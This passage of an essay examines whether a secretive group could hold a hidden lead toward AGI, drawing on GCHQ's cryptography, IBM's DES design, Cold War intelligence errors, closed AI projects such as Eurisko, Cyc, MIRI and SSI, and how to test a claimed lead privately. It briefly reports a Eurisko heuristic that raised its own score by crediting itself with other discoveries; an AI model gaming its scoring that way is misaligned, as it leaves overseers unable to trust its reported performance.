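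Unlike outsiders, a hidden group knows that at least one group can work unseen, because it is doing so itself, and it should take seriously the possibility that others are too. Each additional group also shortens the lead it can expect. In the earlier waiting-time model, going from 72 groups to 92 cuts the winner's average lead by 22% if every group is equally able.

Better searching can find more groups and improve the estimate of how many others are findable, but it cannot measure w. In the example with 20 unknown groups, the chance of an unseen leader is 3% or 74% depending on w. Measuring w would require comparing the results of hidden groups with those of known ones, and nobody can observe the results of a group that is still hidden.

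## Secret leads in cryptography and weapons

Some organisations that hid their results later opened their files, which give exact dates for leads that outsiders did not know about. Cold War records also show how accurately governments judged rivals who were hiding their work.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the information that controls how a cipher scrambles text. Armed forces had to make, deliver and guard keys in huge quantities. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

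James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that two people could communicate securely without sharing a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he had thought this impossible until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line to hide the speaker's voice, then subtract the same noise. This method needs no shared key because the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis proved that written messages could be encrypted in a similar way, but his proof used tables of numbers far too large for anyone to build.

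Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. A colleague described the problem to him one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution overnight, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes their product N. The sender writes the message as a number M and calculates

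C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient can reverse the calculation because she knows P and Q. Anyone else would first have to work out P and Q from N, which is easy for 35 but extremely slow for the product of two very large primes.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, later found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They settle publicly on two numbers, x and q. One person picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks b and sends x^b mod q. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, so both end up with x^(ab) mod q. An eavesdropper who sees only the two transmitted numbers has no quick way to calculate this shared result.

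American academics rediscovered all of this without knowing about GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and Williamson's method that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA cipher in April 1977, and Cocks's method is a special case of it. The table uses the dates in Ellis's account.

| Discovery | GCHQ report | First open publication | Lead |
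|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The first two leads are slightly too long, because the academics made their discoveries before they published them. Ellis says that Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it, so the third lead may be much too short, and the true figure could be up to almost three years.

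GCHQ kept the work secret because, as Ellis explains, cryptography is most valuable when potential enemies know as little as possible about it. It told its intelligence allies but did not make the discovery public until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's report. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently. A director of the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, had also claimed that his agency made the discovery early, but nobody has substantiated his claim.

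GCHQ got little from being first. Like Babbage, it had a lead in ideas but not in working systems. It seriously considered building Cocks's system but decided that the special hardware would be too slow and expensive. When they met in 1982, Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

GCHQ also had no way to tell how long its lead would last. Cocks learned that it had ended when he read about RSA in *Scientific American*. GCHQ was not ahead on everything, either. In 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system that GCHQ had not thought of. It was based on a different mathematical problem and later turned out to be weak.

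### IBM, the NSA and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM designed became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, pieces of the message and the key pass through eight S-boxes, which are tables that turn six bits (zeros and ones) into four. Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack ciphers of this kind. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes from round to round. This helps because the unknown key k cancels out:

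(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The difference between two bit strings, written with the symbol ⊕, has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 elsewhere. An S-box produces some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in the first S-box of DES, a single output difference occurs in 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs, an attacker can use this unevenness to work out the key.

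*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack could also break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key, but not the full 16. Coppersmith, a member of the original design team, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

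One of IBM's rules was that no output difference could occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. If an attack depends on a pattern of differences through n S-boxes, the chance that a pair of messages follows it is therefore at most about

(1/4)ⁿ

The other rules forced any such pattern to involve at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over 12 rounds that is about 19 S-boxes, which gives a chance of at most one in 275 billion. Biham and Shamir later found an attack on all 16 rounds, but it requires the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

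IBM's lead in differential cryptanalysis was about 14 years if it ended when Biham and Shamir began their research in 1988, and 16 if it ended with their publication. The NSA advised IBM on DES and may have known the technique even earlier. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design rules, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. IBM used its lead to make DES stronger. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the attack to read foreign messages.

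Outsiders could see that IBM was hiding something, and many wrongly suspected a deliberate weakness in DES. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* acknowledges that even Biham and Shamir learned of IBM's earlier work only shortly before their book went to the publishers.

Coppersmith names ten people who developed DES. If all ten knew about the attack and each had a 2% chance per year of leaking it, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of no leak in 16 years would be about 4%. The true leak rate was probably lower. The NSA's involvement gave the team a stronger reason to stay silent than most companies can give their staff.

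### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted about four years. American intelligence analysts had expected it to last about eight.

In October 1946, US intelligence analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts did more work. The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949 and, according to the historian Burr (2009), again three weeks after it. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to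 need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the country had very little usable ore. In January 1947 a source at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts noticed that this conflicted with their ore estimate but did not change the estimate. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts knew nothing about.

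The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long to build a bomb as American scientists had taken. But spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved the Soviet Union a year or two, by Burr's account, and its scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work. Without the spies, the American lead might have been five or six years.

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes. More flights and laboratory tests confirmed that this one came from a Soviet plutonium bomb, and Truman announced the news on 23 September, 25 days after the test. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme, and he did not know that the detection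 system existed.

### The missile gap

Eight years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first two satellites in the next few months. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, or soon would be. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes this belief more to the shock of the Soviet successes than to the agency's estimates, but the estimates were badly wrong. The table compares the February 1960 forecasts with the true numbers, from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011).

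| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM. The tests proved that it had the technology, and the analysts assumed that it would build many of the missiles. Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design, because the missile was too clumsy for wide use. It needed large support facilities and a very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

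Some evidence also pointed against a large Soviet missile force. CIA analysts asked American companies what it took to build missile bases and concluded that a substantial Soviet programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no sign of such a workforce. Investigators checked about 95 suspected launch sites in early 1960 and could confirm only the known test range.

The agencies disagreed about how to interpret this. The Air Force thought spies and aircraft were missing the evidence. The Army's intelligence chief thought his colleagues were wrong to dismiss the lack of evidence, because it suggested there was little to find. His objection appears in the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. By then the Army and Navy forecast 200 launchers for mid-1963, the head of the CIA 400 and the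 Air Force 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissenting opinions suited the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

Better evidence arrived over the next year. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had identified two ICBM bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told them in April 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Signals from the test range showed that a second type of missile was coming, which explained why there were so few of the first. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50. The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers,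 and the true number was 91.

### How often people make the same discovery

Academics reinvented GCHQ's ciphers, and many other inventions have also been made more than once. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, collected from histories of science and technology. In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, described 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within a year of one another, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

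These lists cannot show how often a discovery has only one discoverer, because they leave those cases out. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later argued that chance could explain much of the pattern. Suppose that the number of people who independently make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and unrelated events, with an average of μ. Then

cases with three discoverers ÷ cases with two = μ/3

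Merton's figures give 51/179 = μ/3, so the average, μ, is about 0.85. At that average, 63% of the discoveries made would have had a single discoverer. The model predicts only 13 cases with four or more discoverers, but Merton found 34, so some discoveries must have been much easier than others. Allowing for this would raise the share with one discoverer.

That 63% should give a hidden group little reassurance, because its rivals can keep searching. When scientists publish a result, others stop looking for it, so many discoveries with one discoverer would have had a second if the first had not published. Merton argued that this was true of nearly all of them.

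Publication also shortens the recorded gaps between independent discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas date the theory of natural selection to 1858 for both Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, but Darwin had written a private sketch of it in 1842, so his secret lead of 16 years appears on their list as zero. Once a discovery is widely known, nobody can make it independently, so a long gap usually occurs only when the first discoverer was obscure or kept silent. The typical gap on these lists is therefore probably shorter than the lead a secretive group would get from an equally difficult discovery.

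### Sudden jumps in technology

The research group AI Impacts, whose essay on AGI found large jumps to be rare, based that view on its study of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The study took 37 measures of progress, such as bridge length and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and calculated how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend. Ten events clearly put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend, and another five clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead.

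About a third of the measures had at least one of the larger jumps, but many were included because somebody had suggested they might contain one. AI Impacts therefore treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general. The measures averaged about one large jump per thousand years of their history. Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but early ones showed no clear jump in energy per dollar.

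The first nuclear weapons and the first ICBM are both among the ten largest jumps, but neither gave the country that built it a very long lead. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the United States. The United States flew an ICBM over its full range in November 1958, about 15 months after the Soviet Union. An AGI that was far better than anything before it could likewise have rivals only a year or two behind.

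### What carries over to AGI

GCHQ's discoveries took a few mathematicians, very little equipment and, in Cocks's case, one night. A bomb or a missile force needed mines, factories and test ranges, which left traces that aircraft and satellites could detect. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, a small group could hide AGI for years, as GCHQ did with its discoveries. Hiding it would be harder if AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, because large data centres are visible from the air.

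The size of a programme has a large effect on whether anyone will find it. Suppose that observers have a probability c of noticing each site and that the chances are independent. The probability that they miss all n sites is

(1 − c)ⁿ

In September 1961, American analysts believed they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. At 50% coverage, the chance of missing all of ten bases is about one in a thousand, but the chance of missing a single base is one in two. A lack of evidence therefore counted heavily against the existence of hundreds of Soviet launchers, but it would count only slightly against the existence of one AGI group in a rented office.

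Even a small AGI programme would differ from GCHQ in two important ways. Cocks could prove on paper that his method worked, whereas a group with a theory of intelligence has to build and test a system, which takes longer and involves more people. GCHQ also had few competitors. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, yet academics found his method within four years. Thousands of people now work on AI, though their numbers matter less if they are all pursuing the wrong approach.

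A private company would also find it harder than GCHQ did to keep its research secret. GCHQ's staff could go to prison for revealing official secrets, and the agency did not need to raise money or sell anything. An AGI company's employees can leave for a rival, and its investors eventually expect a product.

The intelligence failures show how a group can misjudge its lead over its rivals. American analysts expected Soviet scientists to take as long as American scientists had, and they explained away the calcium shipments that pointed to faster progress. A private group could make the same mistake by assuming that rivals must repeat every step of its work. An AI laboratory could also mislead its rivals as Khrushchev did, by showing a real prototype and letting them imagine a large programme behind it.

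The leads of 3 and 16 years cannot be treated as a typical range, because the only secret leads we know about are those that somebody later disclosed. GCHQ and IBM disclosed theirs after outsiders had made the same discoveries and there was little left to protect. If either had found something that nobody else has found since, it would have had good reason to stay silent, so the longest leads are the most likely to be missing. Very short leads are probably missing too, since historians rarely take an interest in a secret that lasted a few weeks. A historian looking for secret leads in cryptography in 1985 would have found neither of these two, although both had begun more than ten years earlier.

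## Closed AGI programmes, past and present

Outsiders learned about the leads at GCHQ and IBM because both organisations eventually explained what they had done. They can also judge a few closed AGI programmes, because somebody found the code or the people in charge said how the work had gone.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, became known in the 1970s for AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical ideas. It started with about 115 simple concepts and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and arrived at prime numbers and several well-known conjectures. After that its discoveries became dull. Lenat's explanation was that AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics.

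His next program, Eurisko, could do both. It stored each heuristic as a record with named fields, such as when to use it and how valuable it had been, so it could edit its heuristics the same way it edited anything else. It kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising one, and raised the value of heuristics that led to good results. This scoring had a loophole, and Lenat described one heuristic that rose to the top by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries.

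Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Eurisko simulated battles overnight, and Lenat discarded the bad ideas from the results. He won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. In a 1983 paper he gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. Outsiders could not check that split, because nobody entered a fleet that Lenat had designed alone.

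Lenat published long descriptions of AM and Eurisko but did not release Eurisko's code. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, who had studied his thesis on AM, argued that the program could not have worked quite as he described. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM owed much of its success to its programming language, Lisp. Short Lisp programs resemble mathematical definitions, so small changes to them often produced something meaningful.

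While Eurisko's code was hidden, people could believe the program had been far ahead of its time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. After Lenat died in 2023, programmers found the source code of AM and Eurisko in a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory and got Eurisko running again. The code confirms that the program existed and had heuristics for changing heuristics. But the revived program has made no known important discovery, and the code cannot show how much of the war game victory was Lenat's own work.

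### Cyc

Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much on its own. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements that a computer could reason with. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it knew enough, and he hoped to reach that point in the mid-1990s. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

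Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) estimates that after forty years the project had produced about 30 million statements and taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's team had written over a hundred times as many statements as the number of rules he had planned, though a rule and a statement are not quite the same unit, and Cyc still needed people to teach it.

Lenat's company, Cycorp, kept the full Cyc system private, but it gave away a reduced version called OpenCyc from 2002 to 2017 and licensed a larger one to researchers. OpenCyc was mostly a classification of concepts, so people disappointed by it could not tell how much better the full system was.

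Cyc once took an independent exam in Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded in the early 2000s. Three teams had four months to prepare their systems on about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, and the organisers locked the systems away before showing anyone the exam questions. Cycorp's system came last. School chemistry is a narrow test of common sense, but nearly twenty years of private work gave Cyc no visible advantage on it. Companies and hospitals paid to use Cyc, so the project produced something useful, but not a lead on AGI.

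### MIRI's private research

Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept its research secret for a different reason. MIRI wanted to understand advanced AI well enough for somebody to build it safely, but was not trying to build AGI itself. In 2017 it started several new lines of research for that purpose. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would stay private unless MIRI had a specific reason to publish them.

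Soares worried that ideas that make AI easier to understand could also help others build AGI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish, or spend weeks explaining it to strangers.

MIRI reported in its 2020 update that this research had largely failed. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main work. Outsiders cannot check the research, but the verdict is believable because MIRI depended on donations and had little to gain from announcing a failure. Between the two announcements, outsiders saw a well-known group with a budget of several million dollars a year that had decided its ideas might be too dangerous to publish, and a group with a real breakthrough would have looked much the same to them.

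### Why three cases give no success rate

None of these programmes produced AGI or a lasting lead, but that doesn't mean closed programmes always fail. Suppose that each one has the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that three in a row fail is

(1 − p)³

which stays above 5% until p reaches 63%. Even a random sample of three failures would therefore be compatible with almost any success rate below that.

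The sample is not random either. Lenat ran two of the programmes, the second grew out of the first, and MIRI was working on a different problem. We can judge all three only because somebody found the code, measured the system or admitted failure. A group that had succeeded and was still using its lead would have good reason to prevent any of this. Many programmes that failed quietly must be missing too, and nobody knows how many closed programmes there have been.

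### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has far more money than any of these three had, and nobody outside the company can yet say how its research will turn out. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) reported their promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

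SSI published no research in its first two years. For most of that time, its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The company still raised $1 billion in its first round in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. By April 2025 the valuation was $32 billion. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over.

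Sutskever has described his thinking only in outline. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that current models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a very bright 15-year-old who does not yet know how to be a doctor or a programmer but can learn either job by doing it. In July 2026 he said that SSI's research focused on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. This sounds close to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, but Sutskever has not said which aspects he means.

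On 27 July 2026 SSI and the chip maker Nvidia announced a partnership. In their joint statement (NVIDIA, 2026), Nvidia said it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access" to its research. SSI would get Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which would increase its compute tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. The companies did not disclose the sum invested, a deadline or SSI's existing compute, so outsiders cannot work out how much compute it will have. They also did not claim that SSI had achieved any particular result or was ahead of anyone.

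Bloomberg put Nvidia's investment in SSI at $5 billion, according to Verdict, a business news site. The Insider, a Russian news site, wrote that the tenfold increase would come within a year, relying on a report in The Information. Reports differ on how much SSI has raised. CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* gives more than $3 billion before the deal, which fits The Economist's total of $8 billion after it. But SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) already gave more than $7 billion on the day of the announcement. The same article reports Nvidia as saying that SSI had reached significant research milestones, which does not appear in the joint statement.

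**Rumours.** In early August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or its developer. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He said he could not verify it.

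By the following evening, the rumour had become much more specific. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said that SSI's model apparently changes its own weights while it reads a document. The article relied on unnamed experts and a post by an unnamed researcher in Toronto, who had tried a model from an unnamed company. An AI consultant told Globes that SSI's model would not necessarily be better than its competitors, and that constant learning might change its behaviour in unexpected ways.

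SSI released no model in August, and no report of one had appeared by 4 December 2026. Singh's article on neolabs describes SSI as one of the most prominent but doesn't mention an SSI model. Zvi's *AI #197*, from early December, still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. In August, FutureSearch had given an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that nothing would be public by the end of 2028.

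Casado may have been testing another company's model, since Anthropic and OpenAI released new ones in September. SSI could also have a model that it has shown to only a few people. The missed date is a reason to trust Baker's forecasts less, but it has little bearing on whether SSI is ahead, because a group with a lead could still be late or change its plans.

### Other small programmes

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with less data and less compute. Its founders expect demand for AI to grow faster than the supply of chips and data. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion. It is also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and one founder said that even 10% more performance per chip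 would be very valuable. This could be a good business, but if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, rivals would match a 10% advantage in about a month.

Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which has a plan for finding new methods rather than a theory of intelligence. They want AI agents to propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again, thousands at a time, starting with machine learning research. The company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff by December, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company says it built several of its own research tools within days of launching.

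Keen Technologies is older and much smaller. John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, started it in 2022 with $20 million from investors. He thought AGI needed perhaps half a dozen more insights, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and that the finished program would be short enough for one person to write. If he is right about the number, a lead would probably be short. In the earlier waiting-time model, with 20 equal groups, five steps and no leaks, the winner leads by about seven months on average.

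| Programme | Stated idea | Resources | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Overlooked aspects of the brain | About $8 billion, over 50 staff | No model or research |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data and compute | About $1.2 billion | No product |
| Discovery Loop | Agents that run experiments | $1.2 billion, 43 staff | Mainly its own statements |
| Keen Technologies | A few simple insights | $20 million at the start | Public talks and demonstrations |

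Keen has less money than the other three but has shown more of its work. In 2025 Carmack gave a public talk about a system that learns to play Atari games on a real console, watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick with a robotic device. Outsiders could see that it learned slowly and had trouble transferring skills between games, and Carmack discussed both problems openly. Outsiders can't assess the other three programmes in a similar way.

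### What the outside signals are worth

When outsiders cannot test a group, they look at its founders, money, staff, investors and silence. Each is useful evidence of a lead only if it would probably look different in a group that was not ahead.

Sutskever's exceptional record includes contributions to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, and later to AlphaGo and the GPT models. It is reasonable to think he has a better chance than most of finding something new. But he had this record before SSI existed, so it does not show whether SSI's research has succeeded. Lenat was also a leading researcher when he began Cyc. A famous founder does not make a neolab stand out either. Three of Discovery Loop's 43 employees, for example, hold the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award in the field.

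Gross's departure from SSI in 2025 counts slightly against the company being years ahead at that time, because he would have had a strong reason to stay if he had known of such a lead. He may have had other reasons to leave, or a very good offer. SSI reportedly refused an offer from Meta to buy the company, which suggests its owners believed in the work, but they could have been mistaken.

Large investments do not require a lead either. Suppose that a company which succeeded would be worth $1 trillion. Ignoring the long wait and the other costs, an investor could justify a valuation of $32 billion with

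32 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 3.2%

as the chance of success. The investor could therefore think that SSI will almost certainly fail and still consider the price fair. Discovery Loop raised its $1.2 billion four months after it started, before it could have shown much, and Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose fourfold in nine months without a product.

A group's ability to hire depends mostly on its fame and money. Discovery Loop says it received thousands of applications within a day of launching. SSI's small staff could mean that it has found its method and wants few people to know it, or equally that it is still looking. If a group starts hiring people to build large computer systems, it probably plans to train something large, but that would not show that its method works. It would be more informative if several experienced researchers saw private results and then turned down better offers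 to join, but outsiders seldom know what a new employee saw or refused.

Private access by an investor is potentially the best of these signals, since Nvidia has seen research that the public has not. However, Nvidia sells chips to the companies it invests in. NVIDIA announced that its deal with another neolab, Thinking Machines Lab, also combined an investment with a supply of Vera Rubin chips. It has invested in Flapping Airplanes, and NVIDIA (2025) said that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to want SSI as a customer, because SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then. Nvidia was already an investor in SSI by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

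Suppose Nvidia would make such a deal with 90% of famous groups that had a multi-year lead and 45% of those that did not. With these invented percentages, the deal would only double the odds of such a lead, from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100. The access would be much stronger evidence if Nvidia had run a demanding test and published the result. Neither company has said what Nvidia's staff saw or whether they tested anything.

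Silence is least informative in SSI's case, because its founders announced at the start that they would release nothing along the way. They would have kept quiet whether the research went well or badly, as MIRI did while its research was failing. Silence can be more informative when a group that has always published suddenly stops without explanation. The group might have found something, but it might also have run out of results or started to worry about competitors.

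Multiplying the odds once for each of the five signals would be a mistake, because it would count Sutskever's reputation several times. Investors gave SSI money largely because of who founded it, and a well-funded company with a famous founder attracts good staff.

### What a claim is worth

Sometimes a group simply says, in public or to a possible investor, that it is years ahead. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this should change a listener's mind. Suppose that 1 group in 200 has a multi-year lead. Half of the groups with such a lead claim one, and so do a tenth of the others, because they are mistaken or want money. Out of 10,000 groups,

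- 50 have a multi-year lead, and 25 of them claim one;
- 9,950 do not, and 995 of them claim one.

There are 1,020 claims in all, and 25 are true, so

probability of a lead after a claim = 25/1,020 ≈ 2.5%

The claim has made a lead about five times as likely, but 39 out of 40 such claims are still false.

Now suppose that an outsider gives every claimant a test. Eighty per cent of the true leaders pass, and 4% of the others do, so a true leader is twenty times as likely to pass. Twenty leaders and about 40 other groups pass:

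probability of a lead after a claim and a pass = 20/(20 + 39.8) ≈ 33%

Two out of three groups that pass still have no such lead, because there were so many false claims to begin with. If a group fails, the probability that it has the lead falls to about 0.5%, the same as before it made its claim. If a group that passed the first test also passed a second, equally good and completely independent one, the probability would rise to about 91%. In practice two tests would share some weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower.

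The result depends heavily on how common leads are, which nobody knows:

| Groups with a multi-year lead | Probability after a claim | After a claim and a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 84% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.5% | 33% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.25% | 5% |

How much a group's claim to be ahead counts as evidence also depends on how often groups with a real lead make that claim. If only 5% of them do, the claim lowers the probability that the group is ahead from 0.5% to about 0.25%.

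Members of a closed group know more about their system than outsiders do, but most groups that sincerely believe they are years ahead could still be wrong. An outside test would therefore be useful to them even if they never made it public.

### How to run a private test

A test can separate leaders from other groups by a factor of twenty only if it rules out the usual ways a system can look better than it is. The assessor and the group should first agree in writing on what the system can do, what score would count as a pass, and how many attempts it gets. Otherwise either side could choose the most convenient result afterwards.

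The group then hands over a fixed copy of the system before the assessor writes the tasks or takes them out of storage. Project Halo did the same, locking up the chemistry systems before showing anyone the questions. The group can't train on the answers to new tasks, and its engineers can't add task-specific tricks to a fixed copy.

The system should run on the assessor's own hardware with no internet connection, so that people can't secretly help it and it can't send difficult questions to a public model. The assessor can also then measure how much compute the system uses. The group may worry that the assessor will copy its method, so both sides could keep the machine in a locked room, limit who can use it and erase it afterwards.

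A score that the group calculates for itself would not be enough, even if it were honest. For example, OpenAI proposed a shared measure based on perplexity, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify the values the company published because they come from its internal code. Pachocki himself accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends it only alongside other evaluations.

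The assessor also needs a baseline, a conventional system that attempts the same tasks. Both systems should get the same compute, tools, time and number of attempts, and people who know the conventional system well should set it up. Otherwise, a better score could come from more chips or more careful preparation. A system that needs less compute to run does not necessarily need less to train, so a group that claims to learn from less data or compute should let the assessor train its system from scratch. This would also show whether the group had started from somebody else's open model. Training both systems at several sizes would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

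A test of the ability that people attributed to SSI in August might take a week. On the first day, the assessor gives the system the manual for an invented programming language and lets it practise. The assessor then deletes the manual and the record of the conversation, restarts the system, and asks it several days later to write programs in that language. A model that has learned the language should still be able to write them. The baseline would be a public model with the same manual and a place to keep notes, because good notes may be just as useful as changing the weights.

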